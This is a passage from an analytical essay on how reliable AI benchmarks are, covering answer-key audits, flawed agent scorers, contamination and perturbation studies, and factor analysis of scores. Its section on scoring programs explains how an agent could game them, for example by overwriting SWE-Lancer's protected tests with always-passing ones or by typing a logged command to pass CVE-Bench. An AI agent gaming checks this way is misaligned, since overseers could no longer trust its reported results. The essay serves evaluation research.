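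The reviewers also did not select benchmarks for their popularity, and they counted each paper once, so a benchmark that nobody uses has as much weight as one that every developer reports. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review and those in specialised journals. GSM8K would not have qualified, since neither its title nor its abstract contains the word "benchmark". The review also stops at 2024, and researchers have continued to produce benchmarks quickly. NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, received 1,995 submissions to its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025, up from 1,820 the year before, though by no means all concern language models.

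A second large review from 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. The researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they write in their own names. They began with the paper by Raji and colleagues about the "everything" benchmark, followed its references and the later works that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant paper they found. They grouped the criticisms under nine headings, including weak construct validity, poor documentation, commercial pressure, gaming, and tests that have become too easy for models.

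This method can't establish how common a problem is, because it collects criticism. By default, Eriksson and colleagues left out papers that propose benchmarks, which are the papers that Bean and colleagues counted. But the critics had often examined particular tests closely, so their work shows how a score can mislead. One model appeared to be very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays when it was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains. A codebook question about whether the task looks plausible would not have caught this, because diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays is a plausible task.

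The two reviews overlap on definitions and statistics. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of four social bias benchmarks, which found severe weaknesses in how all four defined what they measured, with terms such as "stereotype" left unspecified. They also cite a study of 24 leading language model benchmarks, of which at most ten (42%) involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. The figure in the larger review was 16.0%. Prominent benchmarks may be somewhat better, or the study's criterion may have been looser, since repeated runs were enough to meet it.

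*EvalSafetyGap* takes the two reviews together as grounds for caution about using benchmark results alone to assure policymakers that a model is safe or capable. The reviews support similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent. Both borrow their definition of a benchmark from Raji and colleagues, and Raji co-wrote the review by Bean and colleagues.

The two papers differ more on what to do. Bean and colleagues advise people who want to build better benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues doubt that advice is enough, because researchers gain more from publishing new models and methods than from careful evaluation, and companies use high scores in their marketing. They want a standard way for regulators to judge which benchmarks deserve trust, and warn against using citation counts for this. The eight-part checklist is an obvious candidate, and Bean and colleagues suggest also using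 it to evaluate existing benchmarks. But its questions would have to be much more precise before a regulator could rely on it, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance on whether it defined what it was measuring.

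## Audits of questions, answer keys and scoring

Auditors examine the tests directly, which the reviewers of the 445 papers did not do. They check whether the answer key is right, whether the scoring program accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, and whether the questions cover the stated construct.

### Errors in the answer key

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for years developers used it as a standard test of general knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option.

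More than 9% of the sampled MMLU questions failed the audit. The sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, so the estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%. That estimate includes unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys.

The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer key. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C was marked correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C incorrect. Some chemistry questions were missing an option because a program had misread line breaks in the source. The experts agreed fairly well on whether a question was faulty, with κ ranging from 0.64 to 1.0 in the five subjects where the researchers measured it.

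Gema and colleagues also report that the errors change which model ranks first, but their evidence for this is weaker. On virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to joint first after they removed the faulty questions. But it had been only three points behind the leader, and with 43 sound questions left, one question separated first place from fifth. In another subject, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing bad questions can't explain that drop, since roughly 80 of the 100 would have to be bad. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results.

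Newer and harder benchmarks have had more errors. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The research group Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, audited it in 2026. In May, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure was 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Models scored higher on the new version, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes their ranking as similar.

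Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, had experts examine the chemistry and biology questions and objected to 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports the reply from the exam's makers, who said that expert physicians often disagree on complex health topics. On one health-related subset, the disagreement rate was 18%, rising to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The method of review therefore accounts for part of FutureHouse's figure, but even 18% is high for a test that marks every answer right or wrong.

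In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores. After the revisions, seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the full set and 30 to 40 points higher on questions with a revised problem or answer. On those questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%.

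These gains are weaker evidence for the revisions than they seem, because the team used models' answers to help find suspect questions and, in some cases, to propose repairs. Scores would also rise if a reviewer wrongly changed a key to the answer most models give. The team also works at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the seven, though Qwen gained no more than the others.

### What wrong keys do to a score

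Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *a* a model's accuracy on the remaining items, and *m* the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. Its score is then

S = (1 − e)a + e·m.

If a fraction e of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 1 − e, because it never matches a wrong key. With 60 wrong keys out of 1,000, it scores 94%. On the original FrontierMath, it would have scored 58% if every error had made the expected answer wrong. MMLU's 6.49% error rate doesn't set as definite a limit, because it includes unclear questions, and a model can often guess what those were meant to ask.

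Wrong answer keys obscure differences between models that score near the ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 60 of them with wrong keys. One model is right on 99% of the correctly keyed items and another on 97%, and neither ever matches a wrong key. They score 93.1% and 91.2%. The second model makes three times as many real mistakes as the first, but it appears to make only about a quarter more.

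The ranking can also reverse. If the weaker model matches half of the wrong keys, perhaps because they were in its training data, its score rises to 94.2%, which is higher than the better model's score and higher than a perfect model could get.

Models differ in how often they match faulty keys. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later corrected, Gemini 3 Pro had matched the original key 19% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 only 8%. The corrections therefore narrowed the gap between them on the full exam from 15.5 points to 11.8. The ranking of the seven models on the full exam did not change, and the ranking on FrontierMath stayed roughly the same. The 2026 audits so far suggest that wrong keys distort models' scores much more than their rankings, which is still a problem for anyone using a score to judge whether a model has reached a given level.

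Models can also help to find wrong keys. Gema and colleagues (2024) had little success with this, because their best method caught most of the errors but also flagged a great many sound questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each item. On one curve, the chance of matching the key approaches certainty as models get stronger, and on the other it falls to zero. When the falling curve fits better, the key is suspect. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys.

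Models also did most of the checking of that 95% figure, with GPT-5.4 deciding the correct labels from the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the method would wrongly mark the answer key as incorrect, and the check would not catch it. Still, many of the errors that Land and Bikel print are obvious to a human reader. Some errors had spread because benchmark makers reuse older material, as when mistakes from GSM8K reappeared in later tests.

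Land and Bikel also measured how often reward models (models that score other models' answers) agreed with the detected mislabels. One highly ranked reward model agreed with 78% of them, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel think that either its training data included the benchmark data or its developers tuned it too closely to these tests.

### Scoring programs that pass the wrong work

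Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but many newer benchmarks test *agents*, models that use tools over many steps to do tasks such as booking a flight or repairing a program. These benchmarks need code to decide whether the task is done. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separate two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. The researchers collected 17 prominent agent benchmarks, turned their requirements into a checklist and applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

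τ-bench tests agents as customer service workers. In its airline section, 38% of the requests are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. An agent passes these tasks if the booking database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the section, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, stored its scoring tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. The agent could replace them with tests that always pass and score 100% without doing any work. KernelBench checked code for graphics chips by running it on random numbers, but it never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. This inflated the measured rate of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points.

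Scorers can also produce scores that are too low. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, partly on live websites. Changes to those sites after OSWorld's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered a leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points.

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer measure how much an agent could gain by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The study did not show that agents on the public rankings had overwritten the SWE-Lancer tests, and an agent that refuses an impossible request on τ-bench deserves to pass. The do-nothing agent's result shows that a score of 35% on τ-bench is no evidence of skill. The KernelBench figure is more direct because it comes from re-examining code that an AI system actually produced.

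The best evidence for the checklist's usefulness is the repair of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to break into vulnerable websites. One of the attacks works by making the database pause. The scorer checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, but not whether it had run, so an agent could pass by typing the command anywhere in a query. This inflated results by 32.5 points. A second fault let agents reach a forbidden server by a shortcut, and fixing it lowered success rates by a further 10%.

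### Why OpenAI gave up two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on reports of bugs and missing features in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it was before the fix. The scorer then runs hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their fix. Some of these tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and published 500 they judged sound as SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

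OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests would run only if the solution contained a function named `get_annotation`, but the description didn't give that name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. The tests for one problem covered three separate bugs, although the description given to the model mentioned only one of them.

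The 59.4% applies only to a subset of the benchmark and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If those 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just 2.7 percentage points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

A model could score above that ceiling by remembering the answers, and OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

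OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. This is convincing for the last few points, but it doesn't apply to the large early gains, and OpenAI says that the benchmark gave a strong signal at first. The audit was also one-sided because it examined problems that a model had failed, which mostly reveal tests that are too strict. Finding tests that are too lenient requires checking the solutions that passed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that did this and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now has the label "Flawed".

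As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type from Scale AI. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 for closer study. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 did not get the same scrutiny, so both counts may be too low. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Its author reported the problem to the benchmark's makers and got no reply.

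By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, those passes must include broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. A benchmark with some faults that raise scores and others that lower them can overstate one model's ability and understate another's, and readers can't tell which from the total score.

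### Whether the items cover the construct

An item can have a correct answer key and a fair scorer and still test the wrong thing. Checking by hand whether benchmarks cover a particular use means reading thousands of items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for this. The user describes a use, such as "creating Matplotlib visualizations", and a language model writes three sample questions that would test it. The tool then finds the most similar items among 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and another model removes the obviously irrelevant ones.

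The researchers then varied one detail of a request at a time. For "write a function in Python", 86.7% of the retrieved items were relevant, compared with 74.1% for C++, 47.8% for Rust, 34.6% for JavaScript, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A firm that writes its software in Go would learn little directly from a high "coding" score on these benchmarks. The percentages varied less for stories, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction.

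These percentages describe search results, not the languages' shares of all coding items. They also depend on a language model's ratings of relevance. Ten specialists checked the model's ratings on other requests, and their averages were similar in most categories. In one category, though, the model's average was 0.88 and the specialists' was 0.58, and the specialists often disagreed among themselves. The gap between Python and Go is too large to be explained by rating errors, and a simple keyword search gave the same pattern. Smaller gaps, such as the one between Java and JavaScript, are less reliable.

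A gap in coverage also matters only if performance differs across it. If models that write good Python always write good Go, a Python test is enough for both, but counting items can't show whether this is true. Diddee and colleagues began to test this by ranking eight models on the retrieved items and on an established test for the same use. The rankings agreed in some cases and reversed in others. For questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice quiz came near the bottom on items where the task was to find the most likely continuation of a text. But one of those items was about *how to learn about* ancient Hinduism, which a model could complete sensibly while knowing almost nothing about the religion. This reversal may therefore be due more to the retrieved items than to the quiz.

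Repairing a benchmark can reduce what it covers. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in fields where experts can settle what is correct, such as mathematics and chemistry, and moved doubtful questions from fields like the humanities to the uncertain group. Dropping that group leaves a cleaner exam that covers less of what the original was meant to test.

### Good items solved the wrong way

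An item that passes every check can still mislead, because an auditor sees the question and the key but not how a model reaches its answer. One SWE-bench Verified task is to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that it doesn't query its database when a login attempt has no username. An engineer reading the task would find nothing wrong with it. But GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix from memory when given the task's number and part of its description, so a pass wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the fix or remembered it.

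Gema and colleagues found that in MMLU's law and formal logic subjects, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They took this as a possible sign of memorisation. But many of the law questions are faulty only because they don't say that American law applies, so models may have got them right by assuming that it does. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to alter the questions, for example by naming another country's law, and see whether the models' answers change as they should.

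## Experiments that change the questions

Naming another country's law in a question should change a model's answer. Most experiments on benchmark questions instead make changes that should not affect whether the model can answer correctly. Researchers call these experiments *perturbation tests*. For example, a pupil who can work out how many sodas Tina has left can do the same for Omar, who starts with 48. If a model solves only the first problem, its score depended partly on something other than the stated construct.

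Researchers mainly change the questions in three ways: they write new questions of the same kind, change the wording or numbers in old ones, or add irrelevant material to old ones. The rest of the test has to stay the same, which is hard to achieve. When scores fall, the model may have seen the old questions in training, the new questions may be harder or ambiguous, or the fall may be due to chance.

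An unchanged score proves little by itself. In the invented legal test, the program that always prints "tenant" would do just as well on new disputes from the same advice column, or on the old ones with new names. Its score would fall only if the facts were changed to put the landlord in the right.

### New problems to match GSM8K

Bean and colleagues suspected that contamination had raised scores on GSM8K. The most careful test of this is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The team at Scale AI had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took about as many steps. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the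 answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all checks. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

Human annotators also tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. Nineteen of them looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.1 on GSM8K and 4.4 on GSM1k. If anything, the new problems were slightly easier, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in model scores on GSM1k.

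Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Each set has over a thousand problems, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points for a model that scores 85%, and the largest drops were therefore real. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The best models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

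It is less clear that memorised questions caused the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training, so Zhang and colleagues compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the GSM8K test questions. The rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the questions a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data included a few GSM8K problems, had hardly any drop. Developers can also cause a drop without leaking any test questions, by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on GSM8K.

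New problems are useful as a test for only a short time, because developers can train on them too once they are public. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025.

### New names and numbers

Templates avoid this problem by producing as many versions of a question as a researcher wants. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each one 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In other versions, they added steps to the problem or a clause irrelevant to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

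| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps or conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

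Scores fell more when the researchers changed the numbers than when they changed only the names. Based on all their results, they hypothesised that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

The column for extra steps is barely relevant to this claim. In the original version of one question, the task is to calculate the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. It is a harder problem, and anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when there are more steps.

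The drop from new names and numbers is more relevant but much smaller, and critics doubted that it was real for most models. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) tested each model's change for statistical significance. For 21 of the 25 models, chance alone would often produce a change that large. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

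Two of those four results probably come from a mistake in the original paper. Its results table gives Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it the same accuracy and spread on the new versions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version have the same problem. The largest drop (from 50% to 25.6%) and the only significant rise both come from these rows.

Ivanova and colleagues also suspected that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. In the paper's example template, the original question involves 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That gap of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct,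 though, the gap was less than 1 point. These estimates also cover only one template of 100.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked all the templates by rerunning the experiment on 20 of the original models. They found that the new versions do contain larger numbers overall. They then fitted this equation for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂γ + u

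Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and γ measures how large the numbers in the question are. The term u lets each template have its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of being a new version after accounting for the other terms.

The change was significant for eight of the 20 models without γ, but for only four with it. One of the eight, Phi-2, showed no significant drop when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had mainly been making arithmetic errors.

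These results weaken the original claim, but some evidence of a drop remains. If new versions made no difference to any model, about one in 20 models would still show a statistically significant difference by chance. Eight models showed one, although many of the models are related. With only 100 templates, the test can also miss a real drop of a few points. When Ivanova and colleagues compared one model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

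Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the drop either. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over four steps, that difference would lower the model's score by a little over 2 points, but it fell by 8.

They also defend their claim by arguing that a person should get the renamed versions of a question either all right or all wrong, depending on whether they understand it. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed a renamed version of a question it had answered correctly, even though the arithmetic was identical. This inconsistency is better evidence of fragility than the drop in the average. But they assume that people would be almost perfectly consistent and report no test of people, which is the control that makes GSM1k convincing.

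All these models are now old, and GPT-4o showed no drop from new names and numbers even in 2024. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun posted on the forum LessWrong, tried 1,000 of the template questions on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and treats the benchmark as saturated. A model that gets nearly everything right has no room for a large drop, so researchers can no longer learn much about the best models from these questions.

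### Irrelevant clauses

The drops in the table's last column are far too large to be chance, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that they were significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

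Some of these errors are plain mistakes. In one question, the task is to find what Liam should pay now for his school supplies, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated last year's bill instead. Other questions are less clear. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the expected answer, but a careful reader could wonder why it was included.

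*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested whether ambiguity accounts for the drop. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses in the same style, of which 945 were usable. The three models' scores fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

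So current models still make these "mistakes", but mostly on clauses that another model labeled ambiguous. This is good evidence against a general inability to ignore irrelevant facts. With 117 questions, the rerun could easily have missed a drop of 3 points, but not a drop of 30. The weakness is that a language model did the filtering. If models tend to make errors on the same clauses, GPT-5.5 would have removed the questions that the others get wrong, whether or not people find them ambiguous. A second model that filtered the same clauses kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the two agreed poorly (κ = 0.32), although the drop disappeared with either selection. Asking people whether the clauses are ambiguous would be a better check.

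*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses a more precise control. For each misleading clause, the researchers wrote a filler clause with the same numbers but no suggested calculation. When models wrote out their working, this filler caused about half as large a drop as the misleading clause. Filler without digits caused no detectable drop. The harm therefore came from both the stray numbers and the suggested calculation, rather than from the extra length.

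One explanation is that models treat everything in a question as if it were included for a reason. This is usually sensible, but it should cause errors when the question is faulty. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports a test of five OpenAI models that included nonsensical problems, similar to asking for a bus driver's age and giving only the number of passengers. One of the models, o3, solved all 213 standard problems in each of five attempts, but also produced a "solution" to 29% of the nonsensical ones. A perfect score on ordinary word problems is therefore not evidence that a model will detect when a problem makes no sense.

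### Whether a drop shows an absence of reasoning

Even a real drop in score is weak evidence that a model can't reason. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, turning the text into a series of operations and carrying them out. They count only the first step as reasoning, so a model could reason perfectly and still lose points when larger numbers make the operations harder to carry out.

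Zhang and colleagues give the best reply, which holds even when contamination causes the drop in score. The drop measures how far the old score exaggerated a model's ability, but the score on the new problems is a better guide to that ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k and still solved more than half of the new problems, none of which it could have memorised. Mirzadeh and colleagues could answer that Phi-2 had learned the usual solution patterns and that the new problems follow the same ones. GSM1k can't rule this out because its makers carefully designed it to resemble GSM8K.

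### Languages that nobody speaks

Ruling it out requires tasks on which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, built such tasks from invented languages. ("Stochastic parrot" is a popular name for a system that only recombines patterns from its training text.) They described the rules of each language in English and gave no examples of correct output. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, testing Qwen3 with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode.

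In one task, the models had to write a story of about 20 sentences in a language made of letter pairs that are rare in English. As a control, the researchers showed them the same list of pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. If the models were only echoing the prompt, both stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, rare pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs in the invented language and 0.2% in ordinary English. Llama 3, the only model without instruction tuning, showed no reliable difference.

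In a second task, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the models were also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, they all chose less closely related verbs. This went against a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The translation tasks were much harder. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and a correct translation must follow about 15 such rules at once. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. The hardest task had about 17 rules and required answers in numbers and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer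 key exactly.

The successes are strong evidence that some models can follow the meaning of an instruction even when it conflicts with the usual patterns of text. Searches of large training collections found nothing from which the models could have copied their answers. Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown only a kind of abstraction that they think reasoning requires, not reasoning itself.

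The models that struggle with invented languages do well on standard benchmarks (OLMo 2 scores 87.6% on GSM8K). Either the two kinds of test measure different abilities, or the standard benchmarks don't measure what their makers say they do. Zimmerman and colleagues prefer the second explanation and cite GSM-Symbolic in support.

This is the weakest part of the paper. A model can fail a very hard translation task and still be good at school mathematics, just as a person can. The researchers didn't report how people do on these tasks, and most people would struggle to keep track of 17 unfamiliar rules. The tasks also differ from GSM8K in too many ways to show which difference matters. To test their suspicion more closely, the researchers could teach a model one of the invented languages, check that it can read it, and then give it GSM8K problems in that language with the same numbers and steps.

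## Statistical models of what benchmarks have in common

Researchers can also study a benchmark without changing its questions, by comparing existing scores from many language models on many tests. Scores on two mathematics tests, for example, should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history test. Psychologists have long used statistical models to look for this pattern in people's test results, and several teams have now fitted the same kinds of model to AI benchmark scores.

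### How factor analysis works

*Factor analysis* tries to explain the scores on many tests with a few unobserved variables, or *latent factors*. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Each language model has its own such equation. Here x is the list of the model's benchmark scores, each minus the average for that benchmark, and f is the model's position on each factor. L contains the *loadings*, which are the effects of each factor on each benchmark. Everything the factors don't account for is in e, such as luck, a confusing answer format, or a skill that only one benchmark requires.

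In this invented example, four models take two tests of mathematics and two of general knowledge. The average on every test is 60.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| B | 79 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| C | 41 | 38 | 79 | 81 |
| D | 39 | 42 | 40 | 38 |

The two mathematics columns correlate at 0.99 and the two knowledge columns at almost exactly 1, while every correlation between mathematics and knowledge is close to zero. Two factors, one for each pair of tests, therefore reproduce the table well. If history has a loading of 20 on the knowledge factor and 0 on the mathematics factor, and model B is at −1 on the knowledge factor, the equation predicts a history score of 60 − 20 = 40 for B. B's actual score is 41, so e is 1.

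Suppose developers had released only models like A and D, which are either good at everything or bad at everything. The scores in all four columns would rise and fall together, and one factor would be enough to explain them, even though the tests were the same. The number of factors therefore depends on which models are in the sample as well as on what the benchmarks test.

An *exploratory* analysis estimates all the loadings from the scores. In a *confirmatory* analysis, researchers first set some loadings to zero, for example by assuming that general knowledge doesn't affect algebra scores, and then check how well the model fits the scores.

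### One factor for ten benchmarks

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran an exploratory analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Only one factor explained more variance than a factor from random data would. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. When scores are standardised and there is a single factor, a loading is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor, so this factor accounts for at least 58% (0.76²) of the variance on each benchmark.

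A reader who sees ten scores for a model is therefore getting much less than ten separate pieces of information. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, put a number on this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested 4,576 open models on six benchmarks. They split the variation in scores into independent directions, took the share λ that lies along each one, and calculated

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆²)

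The measure would be 6 if all six directions had equal shares of the variation, and 1 if one direction had all of it. The leaderboard's value was 1.7. Two of its benchmarks, a set of difficult puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and a harder successor to MMLU called MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so the average included nearly the same information twice. The average also hid real differences, since the model ranked first overall was 441st in mathematics. Sha and Zhao recommend using the measure to find redundant tests, but warn against reading it as a count of abilities.

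Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct, but ten different abilities that tend to improve together would also explain their result, as in the invented example with only models A and D. If a developer with more money and better data improves all of a model's abilities at once, one factor will fit the scores even if the benchmarks require different skills.

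The team also tried to measure something different, using tests adapted from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, so both ranked the models in mostly the same order. One exception was the picture version of Raven's matrices, a test that involves finding the missing figure in a grid of nine. Scores on it were almost unrelated to the general average (a correlation of 0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles.

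Most benchmarks lack this combination of convergent and discriminant evidence. But the 0.87 correlation comes from only six models, so by the usual formula it is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.99.

### How much of the factor is model size

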